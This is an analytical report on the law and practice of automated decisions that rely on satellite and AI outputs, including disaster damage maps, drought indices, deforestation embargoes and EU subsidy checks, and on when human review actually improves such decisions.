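- At Level IV, they are irreversible and perpetual.

Software can make the decision alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The weak point is that reversible harm can still be serious. A department could class a loan refusal as Level II because the farmer can apply again next year, even if missing one planting season would ruin the farm.

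The US rule is a memo that the Office of Management and Budget sent to federal agencies in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Senior AI officials can waive these requirements. The memo does not bind states or counties, which handle much of the country's disaster response, and a person harmed by a breach can't sue under it.

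### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by intended use and lists the high-risk uses in Annex III. In the text reproduced by AI Act Documents, point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce or reclaim it. Point 5(d) covers systems used to dispatch emergency services or set their priorities.

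Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems but does not require a person to take each decision. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. According to *Article 14 human oversight*, they must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that the Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. No fixed limit would therefore prevent one official from overseeing a thousand benefit decisions alone, but the oversight would have to be effective.

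A developer can also claim an exemption for a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as income or behaviour.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, gives the most detailed guidance on these categories. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). The Commission's companion document, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

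Satellite monitoring of EU farm subsidies is hard to classify under this draft. The draft gives the example of a system that flags benefit applications for a human case handler to investigate, and classifies it as high-risk because a flag can delay or endanger the benefit. A yellow or red flag on a farmer's parcel can have much the same effect. But the draft's list of essential assistance includes social security, minimum income, housing support and similar help, not farm subsidies. A paying agency could argue that the subsidy is business support, while a farmer with a few hectares could argue that it pays for food and heating. Either reading is possible because the list is only illustrative.

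### Duties that start in 2027 or later

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union (EU)'s *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not in place on time.

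Many existing systems have longer to comply. A developer that lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private ambulance company could therefore use an old dispatch system indefinitely if its design does not change significantly, while a public fire service would need the same system to comply by 2030.

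Microsoft's lab trains a new damage-mapping model for each disaster, and the regulation doesn't specify whether each new model counts as a significant change. If each one does, the exemption ends with the first disaster after the deadline. But if the design includes the training method, the developer could argue that it hasn't changed.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*.

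The wording of the AI Act supports two readings of whether the right in Article 86 already exists. AI Act Documents' *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the postponement names only sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests the right is already in force. But the test for what counts as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a bank or agency could argue that no system legally has the status that triggers the right until December 2027.

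The right is also fairly narrow. AlgoSoc notes that it matters only when the GDPR does not already entitle the person to an explanation. It could be useful where an official uses software to help make a decision, because the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply.

### Four cases compared

The table applies these laws to four hypothetical decisions. The entries are interpretations of the legal texts, not court rulings, and the first column assumes that the decision is made in the EU.

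| Decision | EU AI Act | Data-protection law in the EU, UK or Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| A damage map orders search teams | Clearly covered | Probably not covered |
| A drought index withholds a payment | Not covered for crop insurance, arguable for public relief | Arguable for an individual |
| A deforestation flag blocks a loan | Probably not covered | Arguable for an individual, not covered for a company |
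| A soil map restricts burning | Probably not covered | Arguable if an individual is refused a licence, not covered for the map itself |

### A damage map that orders search teams

Under the draft guidelines, emergency first response can include search, rescue and evacuation. The guidelines also describe a wildfire system that predicts how a fire will spread and recommends where to send staff. The Commission classes this system as high-risk, even though staff still make the decision. A damage map that shows a rescue service which streets to search first also recommends where to send staff.

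The maps in the documented cases only gave advice, which makes their status less clear. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a help page with the same examples, puts general forecasting, such as identifying flood-prone regions, outside point 5(d). It also exempts two kinds of tool that are closer to dispatch:

- A tool that interprets flood or wildfire risk before a probable emergency is exempt if analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm its results.
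- A tool that shows a commander existing facts, such as where casualties are, is exempt if it does not evaluate them to set priorities.

A damage map goes beyond reporting facts because the software assesses how badly each building is damaged, but it doesn't have to recommend which responders should go where. Because intended purpose matters under the Act, a developer who offers the map for "general awareness" has a stronger argument for exemption than one who advertises it for dispatch, even if the software is identical.

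The exemption for checked forecasts depends on people checking the output, but once a system is exempt, Article 14 no longer requires its developer to help those people understand its errors. For example, a commander checking the output may lose the right to be told that the software confuses shadows with rubble.

Data-protection law adds little here because, although a building can be linked to its residents, the agency is deciding where to send a team rather than ruling on any person's rights. The US memo would probably apply to a federal rescue team, because the map affects human safety, but not to a county sheriff who used the same map.

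### A drought index that withholds a payment

The only insurance uses on the AI Act's high-risk list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The draft guidelines exclude claims handling. A crop insurer's wrongful refusal to pay is therefore outside the list, both because it concerns crop insurance and because it is a claims decision.

Public drought relief is more likely to be covered, because a government payment that keeps a poor household fed looks much like the social assistance in the draft's list. But point 5(a) concerns the eligibility of natural persons, and an index measures rain or harvests across a district. An agency could argue that its software evaluates the weather rather than any individual. The draft also excludes claims by companies, so a family that runs its farm through a company might lose protection that its neighbours have.

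A simple index may not count as AI under the Act, whose definition depends on a system's capacity to infer how to produce an output. The Act's introductory notes exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. A formula that pays $50 when 200 mm of rain falls only follows such a rule. A machine-learning model that estimates harvests, as in Madhya Pradesh, would fit the definition.

Many contracts use a model to turn satellite data into millimetres of rain and a formula to turn the rain into money. It would be odd if an agency could avoid the Act by separating them. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that the draft covers interconnected AI systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That suggests regulators will look at the whole chain, but a plain formula is not an AI system, so it remains arguable whether separating the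 two would avoid the Act.

Article 22 of the GDPR avoids this problem because it covers any automated processing, however simple. It could apply once an insurer uses the index to refuse a named farmer a payout. The insurer would probably rely on the exception for contracts and offer human intervention. However, if payment under the contract depends on rainfall, the reviewer can correct a wrong rainfall figure but can't pay for a crop that pests destroyed. The farmer's real complaint may be about the terms of the policy, which the law on automated decisions does not cover.

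These EU rules do not help a soybean grower in Sehore, and India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22.

### A deforestation flag that blocks a loan

Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate creditworthiness, which the European Commission's draft defines as a person's ability and willingness to meet payment obligations. A deforestation flag shows that land has lost trees and does not assess either. The draft also excludes systems that assess only the collateral, such as the land a farmer offers as security. A European version of Brazil's credit rule would therefore probably fall outside point 5(b), unless the bank used the flag in a credit score.

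In Brazil, the owner of the invented farm could request a review under Article 20 if software alone refused the loan. The owner's case would probably be strongest against a system like BNDES's "fully automated" link between alerts and lending. The bank might answer that people were involved because INPE analysts had drawn the polygon, but those analysts decided only what an image showed, and nobody considered whether the farmer should get the loan.

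If a bank employee types in the refusal, the owner's argument is harder to make. The *SCHUFA* reasoning would help, because the employee simply follows the ministry's list, and under that reasoning the list would be the automated decision. Brazilian courts don't have to follow the EU's court, but they could find its reasoning persuasive.

These protections depend on whether a person or a company owns the land. The LGPD protects only natural persons, so a company that owned the same eight hectares could not use Article 20, and the GDPR has the same limit in Europe. The credit rule starts with large properties, where company ownership is likely to be most common. The US memo is broader because its definition of high-impact AI includes effects on the rights and credit of an "individual or entity".

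### A soil map that restricts burning

Suppose the government refused burning licences in England wherever a satellite-based map showed deep peat. The actual licence rules rely on field measurements.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to a decision by an English authority, and its list of high-risk uses does not include land-use permits. An introductory note to the July 2026 regulation contrasts high-risk systems with "other AI systems", and its example of bias in the latter is tools that score applications for public permits or licences. This suggests the EU did not regard permit tools as high-risk in general, although such notes are not binding.

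The European Commission must consider once a year whether to amend the list, as it explained in its first report under that duty. Campaigners can use each review to argue for adding land-use decisions.

If software refused an individual a licence, UK data-protection law would help, because the refusal is probably a significant decision about that person. The applicant could ask for human intervention and show the official physical evidence, such as a measuring stick next to bare granite.

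The answer changes if the law bans burning on every square that the map marks as deep peat, with no licence to apply for. The map would then bind every landholder, like a boundary line in a statute, but nobody would receive a decision about a particular farm, so a human would have nothing to review. A farmer could challenge the whole rule, or wait to be prosecuted and then dispute the depth of the peat. A simple fix would be to let farmers apply for an exception, because a refusal would be a decision they could contest.

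### How much involvement is enough?

Laws that apply only when a decision is solely automated give agencies an incentive to add a human signature to avoid them. European data-protection authorities anticipated this in 2018, when they said in guidance that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Brazil's Article 20 contains no such definition, so an agency there can more easily argue that any signature is enough.

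Ibama's collective embargoes show how hard the test can be to apply. If one official spent an eight-hour day reviewing the 544 properties embargoed in Altamira, each would get about 53 seconds. That review might still be useful if colleagues had already checked the permits, or if most cases were obvious. A court could not tell from the signature alone, so it would need records of who checked what.

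The AI Act depends less on this distinction. The draft guidelines class a system as high-risk even if it only recommends a benefit decision to a case handler, so an agency can't avoid this classification by having the case handler sign the decision. It is less clear what the overseer has to do in practice.

### Aid agencies

A government that uses software to choose who receives cash has to consider point 5(a), but a charity doing the same work may not have to. In *AllotNet*, a paper on a model for allocating humanitarian aid, Nowak (2026) reads the provision as clearly covering a non-governmental organisation only when it acts on behalf of a public authority. The wording supports this. If a Spanish city hired a charity to pay flood victims, the charity's software would be covered, but it probably would not be if the charity were giving its own donations to the same families.

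The GDPR can still apply to a charity in Europe that holds people's data. The UN, by contrast, is generally immune from action by national regulators and courts. It has had its own privacy principles since 2018, but a family that a UN agency leaves off a list can't enforce them in an ordinary court.

Nowak applies the AI Act's obligations to AllotNet whether or not the law requires it, with one firm rule: the system may queue people for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. This would prevent the most obvious kind of automatic refusal, but it is a weaker protection when money is short. If 5,000 families are in the queue and there is only enough money for 1,000, the 4,000 ranked lowest get nothing unless a reviewer changes the order.

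The Commission's draft is stricter on this point. Under the draft, a system that finds people who need preventive care falls outside point 5(a) only if nobody uses the results to prioritise, exclude or otherwise influence access. By the same logic, a public authority could use a poverty map to find families and invite them to apply without bringing the map under point 5(a). If it used the map to decide which applications to handle first, the system would probably be high-risk.

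## When does a human reviewer improve the decision?

Laws on automated decisions mostly rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 documents that call for human oversight, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress the official's freedom to disagree with the software, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely.

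Green concludes that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. In most of the research he reviews, they struggle to tell good predictions from bad ones, so they reject some accurate advice and follow some that is wrong. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often made the opposite mistake, overriding recommendations to release defendants and so detaining more people.

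Green also cites an exception in which human reviewers helped. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scored the risk to children.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about what a person will do, which nobody can check at the time. A forest clearing or a blocked road already exists, so a reviewer can often find out whether the software is right. This gives people who review satellite maps an advantage over judges, but only if they check the map against another source.

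### What the experiments tested

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested before it. Some participants also saw a risk-assessment program's prediction. Green and Chen found that these participants still did worse than the program alone and couldn't judge how accurate the program or their own predictions were. Seeing the program's predictions also led them to raise their risk predictions for black defendants and lower them for white ones.

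In a second paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen varied the conditions under which people used a risk assessment. Some conditions improved performance, but none led participants to rely on the assessment more when it performed well and less when it performed badly.

Advice can also change how people weigh a risk. An experiment with 2,140 members of the public simulated two kinds of government decision, pretrial detention and lending. In the lending simulation, seeing a risk assessment made participants more cautious, and they gave 8.3% less aid. A bank employee who sees a deforestation flag might similarly become more cautious about the whole farm.

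These results may not apply to officials. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) notes that the online workers in these studies aren't representative of experts and make predictions rather than real decisions.

*'Just like I thought'* tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed advice that matched their professional intuition rather than following the system blindly, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Similarly, participants in experiments with advice about teachers' performance showed no special deference to an algorithm, but they tended to follow advice from an algorithm or a human expert when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority.

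Relying on automated flags selectively can help or harm, and inspectors would feel that they were using their judgement in either case. An inspector who knows that a district has many licensed plantations has good reason to doubt a flag there, but one who assumes that smallholders break the law will approve wrong flags against them without checking.

### How a careful reviewer can make things worse

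Reviewers correct some errors and introduce others. Let a be the share of outputs that are right before the review, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Then:

accuracy after review = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

The review improves accuracy only if it corrects more outputs than it spoils:

(1 − a) × c > a × s

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong outputs and makes 5% of the right ones wrong. The table shows the effect on 10,000 outputs from four programs of different quality.

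| Accuracy before review | Errors corrected | New errors | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,800 | 350 | 84.5% |
| 90% | 600 | 450 | 91.5% |
| 95% | 300 | 475 | 93.3% |
| 99% | 60 | 495 | 94.7% |

The same reviewer greatly improves the weakest program's decisions but makes the two best programs' decisions worse. With software that is right 95% of the time, this reviewer would have to wrongly change fewer than about 3% of the correct outputs to improve the results.

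Some errors do more harm than others. If a reviewer's corrections prevent wrongful embargoes and the reviewer's new errors only lead to unnecessary site visits, the review may be worthwhile even if total accuracy falls. An agency should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

### Checking maps after a disaster

In the CURSE'26 drone exercise, a data manager skilled in machine learning had to check every damage map. Manzini and colleagues explain that building outlines and road lines may not match the image, and that the place or kind of disaster may be unlike those in the software's training data.

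One failure was unusually easy to spot in this exercise because there had been no disaster. At least 95% of the road length in every mosaic should have been classified as undamaged, but the best result was 89.5%. After a real hurricane, nobody would know the right figure in advance, and a map showing a third of the roads as damaged might look plausible.

People who use the maps may not notice such failures. Participants said they were satisfied with the system's outputs, even though the road maps were poor. They may have been thinking of the building maps, which were much better, but their satisfaction cannot replace checking the maps for errors.

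Mahanta and Johnson report that people caught a serious error after the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025. A system for summarising written reports had taken in government propaganda that looked like ordinary crisis news. The Myanmar Information Management Unit flagged the propaganda during a manual review, and staff at Data Friendly Space, the organisation that runs the system, removed it from the analysis. In the occupied Palestinian territory, the same system treated Gaza and the West Bank as a single area, which hid how much worse conditions were in Gaza. Staff had it reconfigured to report on each governorate separately.

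This is the organisation's own account, and it doesn't include the number of errors its reviewers missed. The reviewers seem to have succeeded because they knew things about the places and sources that the system did not contain.

### Did software beat disaster workers?

One experiment appears to support leaving people out of the decision. In *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) compared a program with 61 people who had experience of disasters. Each scenario had up to five steps. The first three were questions about Twitter posts with pictures, such as whether a post was informative and how severe the damage was, and the last two were about damage in a satellite image and a drone image. The program was right 88% of the time and the people 63%.

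The experiment doesn't test oversight, because the participants never saw the program's answers. It is also a weak test of expertise. Only 12 of the 61 participants were "stakeholders" involved in rescue or relief operations, and the rest were 30 volunteers and 19 victims. The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts.

The scoring also favoured the program. The researchers merged several damage classes to simplify the task, but inconsistently. Minor damage counted as "major damage" in satellite images but as "no damage" in drone images. The program had learned these conventions from thousands of labelled examples, whereas the participants had a short tutorial. A rescue worker who correctly saw a few missing roof tiles in a satellite image would have lost points for answering "no damage".

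Some of the results also conflict. The program reportedly scored a perfect 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, yet its average score was 1.4. If scores run from −5 to 5, as the paper states, the average would have to be at least 4.6.

Dcruz and colleagues suggest that people became less accurate as they completed more scenarios, and attribute this to disaster fatigue. They base this on the busiest participant in each group, but the busiest volunteer scored 63.5%, slightly above the volunteer average. Comparing one person with a group also doesn't show that the person became less accurate.

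People asked for more data about 10% of the time, while the program never did. The scoring deducted a point for each request, but in a real emergency, asking for another image or a phone call to the village may be the most useful thing a reviewer does.

*Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 studies and describes many ways people and software can share disaster work. It can't show whether human review improves decisions, because it doesn't combine results across studies or compare reviewed outputs with unreviewed ones. Domfeh and Dancy also set out to exclude purely theoretical work, but some of the papers they include are conceptual by their own description.

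In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, extra time helped people reject bad advice from software. When the software was wrong, participants disagreed with it 48% of the time if they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time if they had 25. Even with 25 seconds, they accepted about a third of the wrong answers.

### Warnings that people sent too late

Human discretion can also lead to failure. On 14 July 2021, heavy rain flooded the Ahr, a small river in western Germany, and more than 130 people in its valley died in the flood. Forecasts that afternoon already predicted that the river would rise well above its previous record, but the district authority did not tell people near the banks to leave until about 11 pm, when water had already reached many homes.

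Spain's state weather agency issued a red warning, its highest level, for parts of Valencia province on the morning of 29 October 2024. The regional government sent an alert to mobile phones at 8.11 pm, after several towns had flooded. More than 220 people died in the province.

It is harder to say what an automatic warning would have changed. German prosecutors closed their case against the former head of the Ahr district in 2024 because they could not establish that different decisions by him would have saved lives. In Valencia, the investigating judge described the alert as late and wrong in its content. Regional politicians blamed gaps in the information they received about a fast-rising ravine. If they are right, an automatic warning based on the same information might also have been late.

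Still, the accuracy formula leaves out the harm caused by delay, which was evident in both floods. A correct warning at 8 pm is much less useful than the same warning at 5 pm. An official who waits for certainty avoids a false alarm, but the delay puts people near the river at risk. It may be better to send a flood alert automatically a few minutes after a forecast crosses a threshold, unless an official stops it and records the reason. The official could still prevent an obvious mistake, but doing nothing would no longer hold up the warning.

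Requiring human review before a decision takes effect makes more sense for loan refusals than for disaster response, because a day's delay to a loan rarely kills anyone and a wrong refusal can ruin a farmer's season.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer must have the authority to change the result, so a bank clerk who can only pass on a ministry's list isn't a reviewer. But the American judges had full authority and often used it badly, so authority alone isn't enough.

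A reviewer's access to independent evidence probably matters most. Suppose the software and an analyst each miss 20% of damaged buildings. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If both work from the same image and the missed damage lies under intact roofs, they miss the same 20%, and the review catches none of it. An engineer's report, a clearing permit or a peat measurement can reveal errors that a second look at the image can't.

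Reviewers also need time, and Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving them more of it for cases where the software is less confident. An official with eight hours for 240 flags could spend two minutes on each, or one minute on each of the 200 most certain flags and seven on each of the other 40. The second option works only if the software tends to be less confident when it is wrong. CURSE'26's damage classifier doesn't yet include a warning for unfamiliar situations, which Manzini and colleagues list as future work. Until such a warning has proved reliable, a random sample of the "certain" cases should get the longer check too.

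The skill a reviewer needs depends on the likely error. A machine-learning specialist can see that a mapped road line runs along the verge instead of the road, while a local official may know that the road closed years ago. At Data Friendly Space, analysts and technical staff review outputs together before publication. The organization also scrutinizes outputs that affect how agencies allocate resources more closely than background information.

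Finally, reviewers must be able to disagree with the system without being penalised. Mahanta and Johnson warn that organisations which discourage dissent from software will get less accurate oversight. They offer no measurements, but an official who dismisses a correct flag will have to explain why, whereas one who approves a wrong flag can say that the system recommended it. Targets have a similar effect. In Madhya Pradesh, district officials said that staff sometimes did crop checks mainly to meet targets, and an Ibama agent who issues ten remote embargoes a day has little reason to spend extra time on a doubtful one.

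### What an override rate can't show

An agency can have all this in place and still not know whether its reviewers catch errors. It is most likely to have data on the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, but a low rate may mean either that the software is good or that the reviewers are passive.

The table compares two invented agencies that each review 1,000 outputs. For simplicity, neither agency's reviewers spoil any right ones.

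| | Good software, careful reviewers | Poor software, passive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 18 | 18 |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Wrong outputs that remain | 2 | 82 |

Planting known errors tells the two apart. A supervisor secretly adds 50 cases with a known mistake, such as a clearing that has a valid permit or an intact road labelled as destroyed. The careful reviewers catch 45 of them, or 90%, and the passive ones catch 9, or 18%. The agency can then estimate how many real errors there were:

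real errors ≈ real errors corrected / share of planted errors caught

For the first agency, that gives 18 / 0.9 = 20. For the second, it gives 18 / 0.18 = 100, of which 82 got through. Airports test their security staff in much the same way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags.

The estimate is rough when the test is small. Catching 9 of 50 planted errors is consistent with a true catch rate of about 10% to 31%, so the second agency may have had between 60 and 180 real errors. The estimate will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. The best source of planted errors is therefore past mistakes that came to light through appeals or site visits.

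Some of the planted cases should be omissions, such as a damaged clinic that the supervisor has deleted from the map. Otherwise reviewers will learn to look only for wrong flags. Someone also has to check a sample of the overrides, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every wrong flag in the test.

Planted test cases must never lead to a real embargo, refusal or dispatch, so the supervisor has to remove them before anyone acts. In a live emergency they would also waste the reviewer's time, so disaster agencies can run the test during exercises instead, using images from past disasters that were later surveyed on the ground.

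Green wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and a trial with planted errors could provide part of that evidence. Such a trial could also help explain why Ibama staff rejected about 10% of possible remote embargoes in 2024 but only 4% in 2025. If they caught as many planted permits in the second year as in the first, the fall would more likely be due to better targeting than to less careful review.

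## Which safeguards fit which decisions?

How much checking a decision needs before anyone acts depends on how urgent it is, how easily officials can undo it, and whether a wrong action does more harm than a missed case. A planning office usually has time for careful human review, but a rescue coordinator doesn't. The coordinator can, however, redirect a search team by radio within minutes. Officials can lift an embargo too, but the damage can still be permanent if a cattle buyer has already gone elsewhere.

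### When is a flag strong enough to act on?

Suppose a flag has a probability p of being right. Let C_fp be the cost of acting on a wrong flag and C_fn the cost of missing a real case. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

The costs in this table are invented, and only the ratio between them matters.

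| Decision | Cost of a wrong action | Cost of a missed case | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a search team | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Embargo land | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Embargo land, with a fast appeal | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |

If a search team is free, it should go to a collapsed building even if the chance that somebody is alive inside is barely above one in a hundred. But if each trip leaves another building unsearched, a wasted trip does far more harm, and the coordinator should send teams first to the buildings most likely to hold survivors.

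The embargo needs much stronger evidence because a wrongful one does three times as much harm as a missed clearing. A fast appeal lowers the threshold because innocent owners spend less time unable to sell or borrow, but it only helps owners who use it. If half never hear about it or can't afford an adviser, a wrongful embargo does on average 1.75 times as much harm as a missed clearing, and the threshold goes back up to 64%.

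In the earlier example of a region where half of all clearing is lawful, a satellite flag has a 49% chance of marking an illegal clearing, which is too low for an embargo at the 75% threshold. A permit search that finds most permits raises the chance to 81%, which is enough. A fast appeal that every owner can use would also be enough, because it lowers the threshold to 33%. Without either safeguard, an agency has no good case for acting on the flag.

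The rule gives the same 40% threshold for the earlier flood payment example, because a wasted payment costs $50 and a missed flood costs a net $75.

Satellite data cannot determine how much weight each kind of error should get. A conservation group might give a missed clearing a weight of 3 because the forest takes decades to grow back, which lowers the embargo threshold to 50%. A farmers' union might give a wrongful embargo a weight of 9, which raises the threshold to 90%. Choosing between these weights is a political decision, and a programmer who picks a cut-off score is making that decision, usually without telling anyone. EuroGeographics suspected in 2023 that European paying agencies found the choice of thresholds for farm flags "difficult and a bit arbitrary". Lim openly sets the thresholds for disaster warnings so that a missed danger counts for more than a false alarm.

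A model's score of 0.75 can be treated as a 75% chance only if somebody has checked that about three-quarters of the flags with that score are correct.

The rule also shows that inspectors with little time should visit the doubtful cases first, where an inspection is most useful. If a wrongful embargo counts as a loss of 3 and failing to impose a warranted one as a loss of 1, a flag with exactly a 75% chance of being correct has an expected loss of 0.75 whether the agency acts or not. A visit that settles the question is therefore worth up to 0.75. At 96%, acting has an expected loss of only 0.12, so a visit can save at most that much.

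### Software that may approve but not refuse

One of the simplest safeguards is to let software approve a claim but leave every refusal to a person, as in Nowak's rule for aid.

Togo's Novissi programme used phone data to rank rural households and find the poorest 29%, but it missed 53% of the people it was meant to reach, according to Nowak. The government's options for targeting aid by area would have missed 55–67%. A proxy means test, which scores households on visible signs such as housing and possessions, would have missed about 37%, but it needed a national register that Togo didn't have. The software was therefore slightly better than the available alternatives, but its error rate still made it a very poor reason to turn a family away.

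Approval by software can also shorten the wait for households that still need an inspection. Suppose 5,000 households apply to a town for rebuilding grants after an earthquake, and the town's surveyors can inspect 240 houses a day. Inspecting every house would take about 21 days. If aerial photographs show that 1,200 houses have plainly collapsed, the town can approve those at once, and the surveyors can finish the other 3,800 in about 16 days. An intact roof in the photographs never counts against a family and only means that a surveyor has to inspect the house.

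Residents who disagree with the result of a street inspection could ask for a second inspection indoors. If 10% of the 3,800 did so and each indoor inspection took twice as long, the extra work would take about three days.

Approving applications this quickly would lead to some mistakes. If 2% of the 1,200 were wrong, 24 households would receive money they shouldn't have. A fixed budget would create a more serious problem, because quick approvals could use up the money before the surveyors reach the hidden damage. The town would have to hold back a share for the later cases and set a deadline for deciding them, since a household whose application is never decided gets no money, just as if it had been refused.

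### Notice and appeals

Whether an agency should give notice before or after it acts depends on what the person affected could do with the warning. *Guia de boas práticas para implementação do Embargo Remoto de áreas desmatadas* (Valdiones, Lima and colleagues, 2022), a best-practice guide to remote embargoes for Brazilian environmental agencies, recommends that the agency notify the holder of a registered property and open a case before it issues the embargo. If nobody has registered the land, the agency should issue the embargo at once, with a notice in the official gazette and a deadline for replies.

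Ibama's collective embargoes reverse that order for registered land. The guide is useful evidence in the dispute over hearings because its writers oppose illegal clearing. They come from MapBiomas and other groups that want remote embargoes to be used on a large scale and to be as automatic as possible.

The same guide also shows the danger of a slow procedure. MapBiomas validated more than 200,000 deforestation alerts between 2019 and 2021 and found signs of irregularity in 98% of them. Valdiones and colleagues report that the authorities had taken some action on only about 7% of the alerts, covering 27% of the cleared area, so the usual mistake in those years was to do nothing. A short, fixed notice period, such as ten days, would suit clearing that Prodes finds months later. For clearing still under way, the agency could act first and write to the registered holder the same day.

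An appeal needs a deadline for the agency as well as the owner, and the rules must specify what happens if the agency misses it. The agency loses nothing by delaying if the embargo continues, but offenders benefit from the backlog if every embargo lapses. One compromise would be to suspend the embargo only when the owner has filed specific evidence, such as a permit number, and the agency has failed to check it in time.

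Site visits take much less staff time when agencies save them for appeals. If a tenth of the owners of remotely embargoed land appealed and asked for a visit, Ibama would need about 100 agent-days a year instead of the 1,000 needed to visit them all. However, nobody would visit owners whose land was wrongly embargoed but who did not appeal.

### How farmers correct a claim in the EU

The EU's Area Monitoring System, which checks farm subsidies by satellite, combines notice, evidence from the farmer and site visits. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1173* (2022) requires the national authority to tell the farmer when the data suggest that a parcel breaks a payment condition. The farmer can then change the claim, withdraw it for that parcel or send more evidence. Each country sets a final date for changes, at least 15 days before the first payment. If the authority corrects the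 claim itself, it must make sure the farmer knows and can object.

A farmer who corrects a claim in time pays no penalty. The Commission reasons that penalties aren't needed as a deterrent when the authority checks everyone. Under the old system of checking 5% of farms, somebody who overclaimed by €100 had a 95% chance of keeping the money, so only a penalty above €1,900 would have made overclaiming lose money on average. If satellites catch 90% of false claims, a penalty of about €11 is enough.

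This argument has a weakness, because €11 is still more than zero. A dishonest farmer can overclaim, wait for a flag and withdraw the claim without losing anything. The regulation limits this by ending the right to make changes once the farmer learns of a planned on-the-spot check.

In 2023, farmers used their right to correct claims on 3.3 million hectares, or 2% of the EU's farmland, according to the European Commission's *Operation of the new delivery model by the Member States* (2026). The Commission presents these changes as penalties avoided, but some of the original claims may have been correct, since a farmer might give up a disputed strip of land just to get the rest of the money on time.

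Irish figures give a better idea of how often the flags are wrong. Between July and September 2024, Ireland's agriculture department sent 3,341 notifications about crops that seemed to differ from the farmer's claim, according to Agriland's *How many AMS notifications were sent for incorrect crops?* (2024). Farmers rejected 53% of them and sent 1,416 photographs, using an app that records where each picture was taken. The department accepted 76% of the photographs, or about 1,076. If each photograph answered one notification, at least 32% of the notifications were wrong.

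The department found the other photographs inconclusive and had to send inspectors. The work was still going on at the time of the report, but the department had found that 29% of those parcels had a different crop from the one claimed.

The agriculture minister said the system was performing to a very high standard. He could be right even though a third of the crop flags were wrong, because the wrong flags affected roughly one in a thousand of Ireland's declared parcels, which number about 1.1 million. The software is a reasonable basis for asking a farmer for a photograph, but it would be a poor one for refusing payment outright.

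### What a photograph can and can't settle

Farmers reject some kinds of flag much less often than others. In June 2025 the Irish department sent 1,538 notifications about possible artificial surfaces, such as buildings and farm roads, and farmers rejected 258, or 17%, according to Agriland's *Over 5,500 AMS notifications sent to farmers this year* (2025). A concrete yard may be easier for software to recognise than a crop. But the procedure also differed, because farmers had to send a photograph with every answer to a crop flag, but for artificial surfaces only if they disagreed. Agreeing took less effort, so some farmers may have given up a few square metres they were entitled to claim.

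Having to send a photograph can be an obstacle for applicants. In June 2024, 140 Irish applicants rejected an artificial-surface flag, but only 40 of them sent a photograph by the deadline, according to Agriland's *DAFM* (2024). EuroGeographics called the need for such extra evidence the main limitation of the new control system.

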